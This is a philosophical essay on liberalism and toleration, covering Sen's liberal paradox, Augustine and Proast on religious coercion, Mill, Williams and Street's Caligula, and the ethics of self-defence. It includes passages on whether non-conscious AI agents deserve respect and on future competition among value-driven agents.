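Sen asks for a rule that turns people's rankings into a ranking for society. The rule must work whatever rankings people have and never produce a circular ranking. It must respect unanimous preferences, as required by the Pareto principle, which Harsanyi also used. It must also give at least two people a minimal liberty, meaning that each has at least one pair of options that society ranks as that person does.

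Suppose Lewd decides between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, while Prude decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it. Writing L for "Lewd reads", P for "Prude reads" and N for "nobody reads", and ">" for "ranks above", we get:

1. L > N, because Lewd prefers to read the book and this is his business.
2. N > P, because Prude prefers not to read it and this is his business.
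3. P > L, because both men prefer it.

So society ranks L > N > P > L, and whichever option it chooses, it ranks another higher. If Lewd gets the book, for instance, both men would rather Prude had it.

The proof works even if the two pairs have no option in common. Suppose Ann decides between *a* and *b*, and Ben between *c* and *d*. Ann's ranking is *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, and Ben's is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Ann's right puts *a* above *b* in the social ranking, and Ben's puts *c* above *d*. Both prefer *b* to *c* and *d* to *a*, so the social ranking is a cycle, *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* > *a*. If their pairs were identical, Ann and Ben could contradict each other directly. Adding more people makes no difference, because they might share the preferences that Ann and Ben have in common. So no rule can satisfy all of Sen's conditions.

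Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, trace the circle to information that the rule doesn't use. The rule uses Prude's preferences for N over P and for P over L, but not his preference for N over L, because Lewd decides that pair. Replacing Prude with a man who has the circular preferences L > N > P > L would therefore not change the result. The same is true of Lewd. Two men with consistent preferences get a circular result because the rule treats them the same as two men with circular preferences.

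According to the website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can arise even if the rule allows for people seeing the same event differently. Prude, for example, may see corruption where Lewd sees literature.

### Ways out of the conflict

Sen himself responded by doubting that unanimous preferences always deserve respect. Both men would rather have Prude read the book than Lewd, but Lewd wants to embarrass Prude, and Prude wants to keep the book from Lewd. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on rules for combining preferences than on people learning to respect one another's choices. He later showed that one person who does this can be enough to resolve the conflict. Prude might say that he would rather read the book than let Lewd have it, but that Lewd's reading is none of his business and this preference should not count. Society then has no unanimous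 preference to respect, and Lewd gets the book.

Julian Blau (1975) examined how nosy the preferences have to be to produce the circle. Prude ranks the options in his own pair, N and P, next to each other, but he puts those in Lewd's pair, N and L, at opposite ends of his ranking. In this sense he cares more about Lewd's reading than about his own. Lewd likewise cares more about Prude's reading, since he puts P first and N last. Blau proved that with two people the circle can arise only if both are meddlers of this kind, and he proposed suspending their rights when they are.

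Saari and Petron similarly propose letting a person decide between two options only if nobody else has the opposite preference and ranks at least one other option between them. They prove that this rule prevents circles, and that in every circle of Sen's kind each person suffers from at least one choice he opposes this strongly. They compare their rule to noise laws, which officials enforce only when somebody minds enough to complain.

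These proposals remove rights when people most need them, because someone who detests Lewd's reading, rather than merely disliking it, can stop it. Sen's 1971 reply to his earlier critics Hillinger and Lapham applies here too. They had argued that liberals need not presume in favour of a person's freedom when his choices affect others' welfare. Sen answered that a liberalism which protects only what nobody objects to is an "empty box", because people need protection for the books and clothes that others want to forbid. Saari and Petron's measure is also fragile. It counts the options between two others, so adding a new option could turn a weak objection into a strong one.

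Allan Gibbard (1974) suggested letting people trade their rights away. If Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to, both get an outcome they prefer, and neither has had his rights violated. Keeping the promises is another matter. Suppose there are two copies, and that the men rank the four possible results like this:

| | Lewd reads | Lewd does not read |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | Prude's 4th choice, Lewd's 1st | Prude's 2nd choice, Lewd's 2nd |
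| **Prude does not read** | Prude's 3rd choice, Lewd's 3rd | Prude's 1st choice, Lewd's 4th |

Prude is better off not reading the book, and Lewd is better off reading it, regardless of what the other does. They therefore end up with their third choices, although both would be better off if they kept the bargain. This is another prisoner's dilemma, as the economist Ben Fine pointed out in 1975. Saari and Petron add that if such situations recur and the men care enough about the future, each can keep his side of the bargain as long as the other does. But somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading and that Lewd had no hidden copy, and people would hardly want that kind of checking in a protected sphere.

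Gibbard also found that rights can conflict even without a unanimity condition. Two neighbours each have the right to paint their own front door white or yellow. One wants the doors to match and the other wants them to differ. Whatever the colours, one neighbour would prefer his own door to be the other colour, so a rule that always respects this preference ranks the outcomes in a cycle.

*The Distribution of Rights in Society* finds neither Blau's proposal nor Gibbard's completely satisfactory and acknowledges deficiencies in its own. Robert Nozick gave a simpler answer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), denying that a right is a power to fix part of society's ranking. Lewd decides to read and Prude decides not to, and their choices settle the matter before society ranks anything. There is still another outcome that both men prefer, but that is a serious problem only if their nosy preferences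 deserve to be satisfied.

Chang, however, objects to Dworkin's proposal to ignore even people's preferences about their own lives if those preferences come from moral or political views. If environmentalists enjoy recycling because they think it right, a planner who ignored that enjoyment would have a reason to make them recycle less. Similarly, the zealot's religious objection to forbidden meat should count when he chooses his own dinner, and becomes meddling only when he tries to choose his neighbour's.

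### Tolerating the intolerant

Karl Popper described a "paradox of tolerance" in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A society that tolerates everyone, including those who would destroy toleration, may lose it. Popper thought it unwise to suppress intolerant opinions as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, but he claimed a right to use force if their followers refused to argue and answered with fists or pistols. People nonetheless often quote the paradox as an argument for banning intolerant opinions.

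Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* that an intolerant sect cannot reasonably complain if others deny it a freedom that it would deny them, but that this does not give them the right to do so. He thought citizens should restrict the sect only when they have good reason to believe that their own security or free institutions are in danger. He hoped that living under such institutions would gradually make the sect's members more tolerant.

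In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls was less hopeful. He expected that there would always be unreasonable doctrines that reject some democratic freedoms, and he compared containing them to containing war and disease. The comparison is uncomfortable because the people who hold these doctrines are citizens.

In *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004), Jonathan Quong argues that the basic terms of a just society need not be acceptable to people who deny that citizens are free and equal. Those people keep the ordinary benefits of citizenship, but they have no right to be unreasonable. A zealot could still vote, get a fair trial and hire a hall for worship. If he used the hall to plan the expulsion of heretics, he could not defend himself by pointing out that citizens are normally free to hold meetings.

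This is plausible for an expulsion, but it makes an act's protection depend partly on its aim. Korsgaard's rule that we may resist people's methods but not their purposes protected the zealot with his pamphlets because people are bad judges of each other's purposes. The danger of misjudgment is greater when the judge is a government that can call its opponents unreasonable. Rawls's requirement of good evidence that a movement is dangerous seems safer, though it may let the movement grow for too long.

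Scanlon's essay *The Difficulty of Tolerance* (1996) explains why even decent people find toleration hard. Besides letting others vote and worship, they must accept that others are entitled to help shape what the society becomes, through their example as well as through politics. A parent who tolerates a way of life she thinks shallow accepts the risk that her children will grow up in a society that admires it. The paperclip-lovers' neighbours face the same risk on a larger scale.

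Scanlon thinks the risk is worth accepting because of the relationship that toleration makes possible. Someone who refuses to tolerate his fellow citizens treats the society as belonging to people like him, and becomes alienated from many of them. This also explains why refusing to give the zealot his way is not the same kind of intolerance as his. His opponents want an equal part in shaping their common life, while he wants a privileged place for his creed. He will disagree, because he thinks the truth deserves a privileged place.

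### Whether consciousness is required

All the people in these examples are conscious, but an AI system might have aims, keep its promises and stay within its boundaries without being conscious. Carlsmith is unusually open to the view that others should tolerate and respect such a system anyway.

He gives several reasons. The concept of consciousness may not survive scrutiny, in which case denying someone moral weight for lacking it could one day look like denying it for lacking phlogiston, a substance chemists once wrongly believed in. He also imagines aliens who care a great deal about a feature of their own minds, "schmonsciousness", and find that humans lack it. We would not want them to conclude that they could do as they liked with us. Part of the point of boundaries is also to let agents with different aims cooperate, and cooperation works the same way whether or not the other party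 feels anything. Since the subject is so confusing, he would rather include too many agents than too few.

Carlsmith's doubts about focusing on consciousness concern how people treat agents in other spheres. He is much happier for people to focus on consciousness, or whatever close to it turns out to matter, when they decide what to create within their own sphere. He also needs a way other than consciousness to exclude thermostats, and tentatively suggests looking at how sophisticated an agent is and whether it would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances.

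The first objection to his view is that there may be no one to wrong. If the system has no experiences, nothing that happens to it is unpleasant or disappointing for it, and Scanlon's requirement of a point of view would probably exclude it. People might still have good reason to keep their bargains with it, as they do with companies, but breaking a contract with a company wrongs its owners and staff, not a separate being. The benefits of cooperation also give no reason to respect a system once it has become too weak to provide them.

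The alien example does not settle the matter either. If humans can suffer, aliens who ignore this because humans lack schmonsciousness are making a moral mistake, but it does not follow that every feature of minds is equally arbitrary. The example does support modesty about our ability to recognise which features matter. Caution offers limited guidance, because being too generous also harms conscious people if they go without land or energy so that a machine that feels nothing can keep its share. The most defensible conclusion is that a sophisticated agent's wishes deserve some protection while nobody knows whether it is conscious, especially when protecting them requires little sacrifice. If we somehow learned that it felt nothing, Carlsmith's remaining argument would be the disputed claim that wanting something is enough by itself.

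### What belongs to whom

Spheres protect people only if there is some way to tell where one ends and another begins. Carlsmith admits that this is difficult. He asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and whether a state may tax rich paperclip-lovers to help many poor people who want staples. Telling everyone to respect boundaries does not answer these questions, since whether the tax is a kind of theft depends on whether all of the money belonged to the paperclip-lovers in the first place.

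The answer matters a great deal to people who own nothing. Jeremy Waldron argued in *Homelessness and the Issue of Freedom* (1991) that everything people do has to be done somewhere. A homeless man may sleep only on public land or where an owner allows it, so if the city forbids sleeping in its parks, there may be nowhere he is free to sleep. His neighbours could respect every legal boundary and still leave him with almost no protected sphere, whereas the collector who has spent everything on paperclips still has his boxes and somewhere to put them.

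Drawing the boundaries also requires moral judgements that some agents will reject. A zealot may believe that heresy endangers his neighbours' souls, and that a heretic who teaches it to his children harms them far more than a thief would. The usual reply is that damnation is not a harm the law should recognise. This is surely right in practice, but it is not neutral between the zealot and his opponents. Carlsmith says that his combination of niceness and boundaries is not neutral either, and that drawing the boundaries probably requires values that not every agent shares.

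Children are a difficult case because they live within a sphere that others control. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade because further schooling would threaten the community's way of life. Justice Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that nobody had asked most of the children whether they wanted to go to high school. In this case, tolerating the Amish as a group conflicts with protecting the choices each child will have as an adult.

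### A peaceful world without love or joy

Even if people agreed on every boundary, they might not like the result. Carlsmith acknowledges that love, joy, beauty and perhaps consciousness could disappear from a future in which everyone respects property, laws and democratic procedures. In one version, all the conscious agents gradually die, lose their property or get outcompeted without anyone breaking a rule.

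Carlsmith considers how this might come about in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025. Some competition is bad for everyone involved, as when two countries spend a fortune on weapons to match each other. Both would prefer smaller arsenals, so there is hope of an agreement. Carlsmith is more worried about competition in which caring about good things is a handicap.

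Having good values need not always be a competitive disadvantage. A utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how it finally uses them. But Carlsmith imagines agents like locusts, which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Neither the utilitarian nor the maximiser would want to do that, since both have a use for the galaxy. They also can't negotiate a slower pace with the locusts, because the locusts want to burn things quickly. Good agents may have other disadvantages, such as refusing to lie or having frail human bodies to protect.

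It is uncertain how bad this would be. The locusts would need to be very intelligent to build spaceships and outwit their rivals, and if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain plenty of consciousness. Carlsmith is less hopeful that it would contain pleasure or kindness to the weak. The danger also depends on whether it is easier to defend a galaxy than to conquer one. A commenter on the talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and estimates that letting locusts compete freely would lose only around a fifth of the future's value.

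Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require substantial limits on competition, at least from agents like these. Somebody might have to forbid their creation or limit how fast anyone may expand. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children to keep them from overthrowing him. Such limits are also hard to reconcile with toleration, because a locust that burns only unclaimed galaxies has not intruded on anyone's territory.

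One could instead treat unclaimed galaxies as common property and allow each agent a fair share. This would restrain the locusts and the paperclip-lovers equally, without judging their values, though enforcing it would take enormous power. But many galaxies would still be burned or turned into paperclips. Anyone who wanted to prevent that would have to argue that some values deserve a larger share of the future than others.

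## The view that the right values should prevail

Someone who objects to turning a galaxy into paperclips may reject theories of fair shares altogether. He may say that a galaxy of paperclips is worthless, and that an agent's wanting one gives nobody else a reason to let it have one. On this view, other agents' aims count only if they are worth pursuing or if there is a separate reason to go along with them, such as a promise.

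Many people who think the right values should prevail believe that some values are correct and that theirs are among them. But a person who doubts that any values are correct can still hold this view, on the grounds that he has only his own values to act on.

### Coercing people for the sake of the truth

Augustine was a bishop in Roman North Africa, where a long schism had divided Catholics from a rival church, the Donatists. The emperors punished Donatists with fines and exile. Augustine defends these penalties in *Letter 93*, written in 408 to the leader of a small Donatist offshoot.

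Augustine had once opposed using force against the Donatists. He thought Christians should rely on argument alone, because force would fill the Church with people pretending to be Catholics. His colleagues changed his mind with examples, beginning with his home town. It had been entirely Donatist, had become Catholic out of fear of the emperors' edicts, and now detested the schism.

Augustine explains this by saying that many Donatists had never had much reason for their belief. Some were born into the sect or feared its violent members. Others believed slanders about Catholic worship, or were too lazy to look into the matter. He says the threat of a penalty made them examine their belief. He adds that frightening people without teaching them would be a kind of tyranny, but that teaching seldom broke an old habit unless people were also afraid.

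Augustine concludes that coercion should be judged by whether it drives a person towards something good or something bad. Korsgaard's rule, that we may resist people's methods but not their purposes, is nearly the opposite. Augustine compares the laws to tying up a delirious man who is running to his death. The man will hate it at the time but be grateful when the fever passes, and Augustine reports that former Donatists were grateful too. Their gratitude is weaker evidence than he thinks, because if the authorities frighten people out of one creed and teach them another, many will probably end up grateful whichever creed is true.

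Goldie writes in *Locke on Religious Toleration* that "compel them to come in", a line from Luke's Gospel that Augustine quoted, became the chief text used to justify Christian coercion. Catholic teaching later included the maxim that error has no rights. In *Ci Riesce*, an address to Catholic lawyers, Pius XII (1953) said that whatever does not correspond to truth or morality "objectively has no right to exist, to be spread or to be activated". He did not conclude that governments must always suppress error, since tolerating it might serve a greater good. But on this view, people in error depend on the government's judgment of what serves the greater good, and have no claim of their own to be tolerated.

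The usual reply is that rights belong to persons, not to errors or truths, so the maxim that error has no rights leaves open what anyone may do to a person who is mistaken. The Catholic Church moved in this direction. The encyclopedia article *Error has no rights* describes the doctrine as official until the Second Vatican Council replaced it with a declaration that based religious freedom on the dignity of the person. Catholics still disagree about how this freedom is related to truth. VoegelinView's *Freedom, Truth, and Human Dignity* discusses the scholar Rico's complaint that Pope John Paul II tied freedom to truth so closely that he endangered the rights of people in error. The worry is reasonable, because if people have religious freedom only so that they can look for the truth, someone who has stopped looking might seem to have lost that freedom.

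This reply does not depend on doubt about who is right, so it applies even to a ruler who is right and cannot be resisted. But it needs further support, because the delirious man also has rights, and his friend does not violate them by holding him down. Anyone who uses the reply to protect a heretic must show that a sane adult with a false creed is not in the delirious man's position, which requires an account of what persons are owed, such as Hill's or Scanlon's.

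### Whether force can change a mind

John Locke's *A Letter concerning Toleration*, written in 1685, tried to show that religious coercion fails even on its own terms. Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, published a short reply in 1690. Proast, in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider’d and Answer’d*, reduces the case to five steps:

1. There is only one true religion.
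2. It can save only people who believe it to be true.
3. Reason and argument produce belief, and force does not.
4. So force is useless for saving souls.
5. So nobody has a right to use force for this purpose.

Proast accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. He grants that force cannot convince anyone, but argues that it can make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore, and so helps "indirectly and at a distance". He thinks people ignore these arguments because they take their religion from their upbringing or from someone they admire, then grow fond of it because it is theirs, as parents are fond of even unremarkable children. If anyone questions it, they study only their own side's books and become surer than before. Since gentle persuasion does not reach them, he would use force to lay "Thorns and Briars" in their path.

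He wants penalties just heavy enough to make a person of ordinary good sense weigh the question properly. He opposes burning or maiming anybody because, he says, such cruelty makes people detest the religion that uses it and admire the victims.

This is a good answer to the argument as he states it, and John William Tate describes Locke as abandoning the "rationality argument" in his later replies, while keeping other arguments for toleration. In *A third letter for toleration*, Locke points out that the penalties stop as soon as someone conforms to the national religion, and that nothing is easier than professing a creed in words. So a man who conforms without thinking avoids the penalties, while one who still dissents after years of study remains subject to them. Proast partly admits this when he says that people who examine the matter and find that the ruler is wrong suffer only "some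 tolerable Inconveniences". He also admits that anyone who refuses to submit to the lesser penalties must eventually face the sword, so the penalties are mild only for those who give in.

The claim that force cannot produce belief gives people with different values less protection than it seems to. It does not protect the collector, whose neighbours can reduce the number of paperclips in the street by taking his boxes away, whatever he believes afterwards. It also gives a zealot who cares only about outward behaviour no reason to hold back. Even when the aim is belief, people who conform out of fear may have grandchildren who believe sincerely. And a ruler who could alter minds directly would not need penalties to change what people believe.

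### Being sure and being right

Mill's best-known argument against suppressing opinions is that people who do so assume their own infallibility. In *On Liberty* he gives the example of Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered one of the best and wisest rulers. Marcus persecuted Christians because he believed they would destroy society. Mill argues that anyone who trusts himself to do better should ask whether he is wiser than Marcus was.

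Mill considered the objection that governments must often act on fallible judgements, such as when they levy taxes or go to war. He answered that we are entitled to rely on an opinion only because others have been free to attack it and have failed, so someone who silences critics destroys his own grounds for confidence. This is a persuasive argument against silencing people, but a weaker one against other kinds of force, because a government can make everyone follow a rule and still leave them free to argue against it.

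Even a zealot who admits that he might be wrong can have reason to impose his creed. Suppose he is 90% sure of it, and that imposing it would do 1 unit of good if it is true and 4 units of harm if it is false. The expected gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4, or half a unit, so he should go ahead. He should hold back only if he is less than 80% sure. If he thinks eternal salvation is at stake, a much smaller chance of being right would be enough for him.

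A prince's certainty is poor evidence that he is right because, as Locke observes, "every one is orthodox to himself". If ten princes are each 90% sure of a different religion, and no two of the religions can both be true, then at most one prince is right. Princes this confident are therefore right no more than one time in ten. At those odds, the same calculation gives 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4, a loss of 3.5 units. In Locke's own version, one country would be on the narrow way to heaven while all the others had to follow their princes to destruction.

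Proast replies that he gives the ruler power to bring people to the *true* religion, not to the ruler's own, and he repeats in *A Second Letter to the Author of the Three Letters for Toleration* (1704) that nobody can have a right to use force for any other religion. This is not illogical, since a rule that lets surgeons operate does not license impostors. However, patients and surgeons can agree on how to recognise an impostor, while the ten princes have no agreed way to recognise a false religion. Each prince will try in good faith to follow Proast's rule, and at least nine will use force for a false religion.

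Suppose one of the ten is right, and is also the strongest. If he has better evidence than his own feeling of certainty, the argument from the other nine is much weaker against him. He also won't be troubled that his policy licenses other rulers to impose their values, unless he expects them to become strong enough to impose them on him. Augustine openly denied that the pagan emperors who had made Christians suffer were on a par with the Christian emperors who were now making the wicked suffer. He told his correspondent that the man's tiny sect was gentle only as a beast without teeth or claws is gentle.

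Mill has one argument that still applies to this prince, which is that a true opinion nobody may dispute becomes a dead dogma that people repeat without understanding. This gives the prince a reason to permit debate, but not to let people live by their errors. Almost everyone would stop others from living by some errors. We stop murderers, for example, even if we grant that we might be wrong about murder.

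### Acting on one's own values

A person who doubts that any values are correct can reject Augustine's premises and still hold to his own values when other agents disagree. He has to decide using those values, so he will yield only when they favor it or when he gets something in return. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) illustrates this with a hypothetical case.

Textbooks usually illustrate the prisoner's dilemma with two criminals deciding whether to betray each other, and tell readers to imagine that neither cares what happens to the other. Yudkowsky thinks readers cannot really do this because they feel some sympathy for the accomplice, so mutual loyalty looks attractive from the start. He replaces the accomplice with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which feels neither pleasure nor pain. In his version, four billion people have a fatal disease that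 only a certain substance can cure. Humans and the maximiser must work together to produce the substance, which the maximiser can use to make paperclips. Each side has one chance to seize an extra share, but doing so destroys some of the substance.

| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser seizes more |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans seize more** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

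The two sides meet only once. Humans cannot offer the maximiser anything else, since it cares only about paperclips in its own universe. Whatever it does, the humans save another billion people by seizing more, and most people will feel that they *ought* to.

Giving the paperclip maximizer's aims some weight, as Carlsmith proposes, makes no practical difference here. Whether or not it cooperates, humans lose a billion lives by cooperating and give it two more paperclips. The weight would therefore change their decision only if they valued each paperclip at more than 500 million lives.

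Both sides still have a reason to cooperate, because both prefer the top left of the table to the bottom right. But the reason is purely one of bargaining, and it is hard to act on without trust or a court. (Yudkowsky remarks in the comments that he never said he would defect.) *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, studies computer programs that play the game and can read each other's code. One of these programs cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, so no opponent can cheat it. When two copies of this program meet, both cooperate, because Löb's theorem guarantees that the proofs exist even though each copy seems to be waiting for the other.

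A more sophisticated program from the same line of research also cooperates with its own copies, but defects against an opponent that always cooperates. This is correct from the bargaining point of view, since an opponent that will cooperate anyway gives nobody a reason to cooperate in return. It is also an unattractive way to treat unconditional generosity. If I yield to other agents only to get something back, I owe nothing to those who are generous without conditions, just as Hume's argument gave no rights to creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment.

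People who believe in acting on their own values need not be cold, because those values may include kindness. But this view implies that they have no argument to offer someone who lacks those values.

### Which side one is on

Bernard Williams gave a friendlier version in his 2002 lecture *The Human Prejudice*. He denies that there is a cosmic point of view from which human beings are either important or unimportant. He thinks it is enough that they are important *to us*. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we try to get them out without first asking about their mental abilities.

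The philosopher Peter Singer calls this attitude speciesism and compares it to racism. Williams replies that when racists had to justify themselves, few thought it enough to say "he's black". Instead, they made false claims about black people's intelligence or morals. Williams argues that "it's a human being" works as a reason without such support. He adds that no other animal can ask us to justify ourselves, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them.

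He then imagines creatures who could ask: aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Humans divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species, as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. Williams thinks loyalty to our species is an ethical idea we have been using all along.

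The collaborators appeal to principles that any rational being could share. Williams allows that these might require only a non-aggression pact between species that live far apart. If the two have to live together, the same principles might imply that even tolerating our prejudices leads to injustice, and then the collaborators would be right to give up those prejudices. But if the aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone, a collaborator who objects cannot be sure that his objection is not just another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left for him is "Which side are you on?"

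This argument works against the utilitarians, whom Williams expects to join the collaborators. Other collaborators could appeal to Scanlon's theory, on which people could reasonably reject a principle that allowed others to kill them to improve the neighbourhood. The aliens could understand that objection as well as we can. The milder proposal is also wrong for a reason that has little to do with species. If a human government planned to remove its citizens' peculiarities painlessly and without asking them, many would resist, and an appeal to "stand up for human beings" would not help them.

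The aliens also weaken Williams's distinction between favoring humans and racism, which he based partly on there being nobody outside the species who could answer back. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends him against several criticisms from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, including the complaint that he understates the similarity. Williams acknowledges that lies and violence often accompany group loyalty. Loyalty can explain why humans would fight for their own survival, but it would not determine what we could decently do to aliens who were weak and harmless.

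### The coherent Caligula

Augustine thought that the heretic had a duty to accept the truth, whether or not he could see it. Someone who believes only in acting on his own values will find this puzzling, because it is unclear how an obligation could bind an agent who would still reject it after thinking everything through. The standard example is Allan Gibbard's imagined version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. Harman's contented hired killer might change his mind if he thought harder about his life, but more thought would not change this Caligula's mind, because he already knows all the relevant facts, reasons perfectly and has no other values that conflict with his cruelty.

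According to the philosopher Sharon Street, what someone has reason to do follows from that person's own values together with the facts. She accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula would therefore have reason to torture people.

Moral realists think that at least some reasons hold whatever anyone values. For them, Caligula ought to stop because his values are mistaken, however coherent they are. Sepielli argues in *How Relativism Got Meta* that the wrongness of killing must ultimately come from something about the killing, not from what anybody thinks of it. Most people who condemn Caligula seem to mean this too, since they don't think his victims' complaint depends on his opinion or on ours.

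Street asks realists how they know that they are not in Caligula's position. There are countless coherent sets of values, including those of people who care only about counting grass or clasping their hands. If one set is correct independently of what anyone thinks, she argues, we are probably as hopeless at recognising it as they are, much as the holder of one lottery ticket has probably lost. Richard Chappell, in *Moral lottery* (2011), answers that we know every lottery ticket has the same chance because we know how the draw works. He argues that we have no such reason to think every possible morality is equally likely to be true, and he sees no need to give the torturer's the same odds as ours. He is right that the odds do not have to be equal, but Caligula would assign them differently and find his own assignment just as obvious. A realist has to say that Caligula is wrong about the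 odds too, without being able to show him why.

Some philosophers try to avoid the stand-off by denying that the character is possible. Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must, on reflection, value humanity in himself and in others, so Caligula has contradicted himself somewhere. Smith, in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, rejects the answer he gave thirty years earlier and looks for grounds to criticise people's basic desires in the nature of agency. If an argument of this kind succeeded, it would bind every agent without relying on mysterious moral facts. David Enoch's well-known objection is that Caligula could say he doesn't mind failing to be an "agent" in this demanding sense and is content to be a "shmagent", something very similar that has no commitment to humanity.

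Anti-realists need not agree with Street about Caligula's reasons. On Gibbard's view, to say that Caligula ought not to torture people is roughly to rule out torture in one's plans for every situation, including that of being Caligula and having his desires. One can say this sincerely without believing in moral facts independent of everyone's attitudes, but one cannot add that Caligula has overlooked something. Relativists have another option, which *How to be a relativist* calls intolerant relativism. An intolerant relativist accepts that some norms do not bind Caligula, but thinks that other people are sometimes entitled to hold him to those norms anyway.

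All of them can therefore lock him up. Even if Caligula has every reason to torture, his victims may have no reason to put up with it, because their reasons depend on their own values. Anti-realism doesn't give Caligula a claim on us, even if it means we have no special authority over him. So it need not make us more tolerant, though people sometimes expect it to, on the ground that nobody's values are better than anyone else's.

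It is less obvious what Caligula's guards owe him once he is in prison. A realist cannot settle this by saying that Caligula's values are mistaken, because the grass counter's values may be mistaken too, and nobody should mistreat the grass counter. The correct values might include respect for people who have the wrong ones. If Hill is right that even terrible offenders keep some claim to respect, then letting the right values prevail means treating Caligula decently.

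For an anti-realist like Street, whether a guard has reason to treat Caligula decently depends on the guard's own values. A guard who cares about needless suffering has a reason not to be cruel, and he can regard decent treatment as something he owes to Caligula, who would never return it. But another guard who has also thought everything through may simply enjoy hurting prisoners. Street would have to say that this guard has as much reason to torture Caligula as Caligula had to torture everyone else.

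## When others may be killed or forced

Caligula's guards have to decide how to treat a man who can no longer hurt anyone. While he was free, his subjects had the harder decision of whether it was permissible to kill him. An evil aim might by itself weaken a person's claim not to be killed, in which case they could permissibly have killed Caligula just for what he wanted. Or the aim might count only once he acted on it.

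Almost everyone except strict pacifists agrees that people may sometimes kill an attacker, but the reason is hard to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two justifications. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one has a lesser-evil justification. The person killed had a right to life, but saving the five was important enough to override it. This cannot explain why a victim may kill a man who attacks him out of jealousy, because only one life is at stake on each side. The usual explanation is that the attacker's own actions make him liable to harm, meaning that killing him does not wrong him.

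### Necessity and proportionality

Even an attacker keeps some protection. In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) imagines that you are standing in a meadow when a man who has long hated you drives a truck towards you, turning whenever you turn. You have an antitank gun, and Thomson thinks you may blow up the truck. But the requirement of necessity means that if you could stop him by waving the gun and shouting, you would have to do that instead.

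Whether force is necessary depends on how likely each option is to work. If killing an attacker would give you a 90% chance of survival and breaking his arm only a 10% chance, killing him counts as necessary. If breaking his arm would work 70% of the time, perhaps killing him is not necessary. You also don't always have to choose the option that causes the least total injury. You may push an attacker off a ledge and break his leg, even if you could have escaped by jumping and breaking your own arm.

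Force must also be proportionate to what it prevents. A woman may not use a flamethrower on someone who is about to slap her, even if she has no other defence. Thomson thinks you may kill to save your eyes or your legs, but not your hat or your wallet.

Because of these two requirements, people may restrain someone in many cases where they may not kill him. If Caligula's subjects could have locked him up safely, they had no need to kill him, however monstrous his plans were.

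### Why an attacker loses his protection

Thomson argues that the driver has no right that you not kill him, because unless you kill him, he will kill you and so violate your right not to be killed by him. This also explains why he may not shoot back in self-defence, and why a passer-by with an antitank gun could fire it on your behalf.

This argument does not depend on the driver's hatred. Suppose he has nothing against you, but a villain has injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Thomson thinks you may still blow up the truck. Similarly, suppose somebody pushes a fat man off a cliff above your sun deck. If he lands on you, he will live and you will die. Thomson thinks you may tilt your awning to send him onto the road below.

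In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) replies that a falling man can no more violate a right than a falling boulder can. On his view, a person is liable only if he is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, though he need not be to blame for it. In one example, a man's car breaks down at night near a lonely house, just after his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped from prison. The frightened resident mistakes the man for his twin and lunges at him with a knife. The resident has an excellent excuse, but he knows he is threatening somebody, and McMahan thinks that makes it his responsibility not to threaten an innocent man.

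Others think that only blameworthy attackers are liable, which would protect the resident. Forfeiture theorists hold that attackers lose some of their usual rights by attacking. In *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, Steinhoff (2015) argues that innocent aggressors forfeit only their right against necessary defence. He argues from a principle of reciprocity that culpable aggressors also forfeit certain rights against unnecessary defence.

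These accounts give different answers about whether a man has lost his claim not to be killed:

| | Thomson's account | McMahan's account | Blame required | Steinhoff's forfeiture account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to murder, has done nothing | No | No | No | No |
| Has begun his attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks by a reasonable mistake | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks because of a drug | Yes | No | No | Yes |
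| Attacked, but is now disarmed | No | No | No | Unclear |

### The man who has done nothing

The top row matters most in judging how to treat people with evil values. The man who has wished his rival dead for thirty years has threatened nobody, so on every account he has as strong a claim to life as anyone else.

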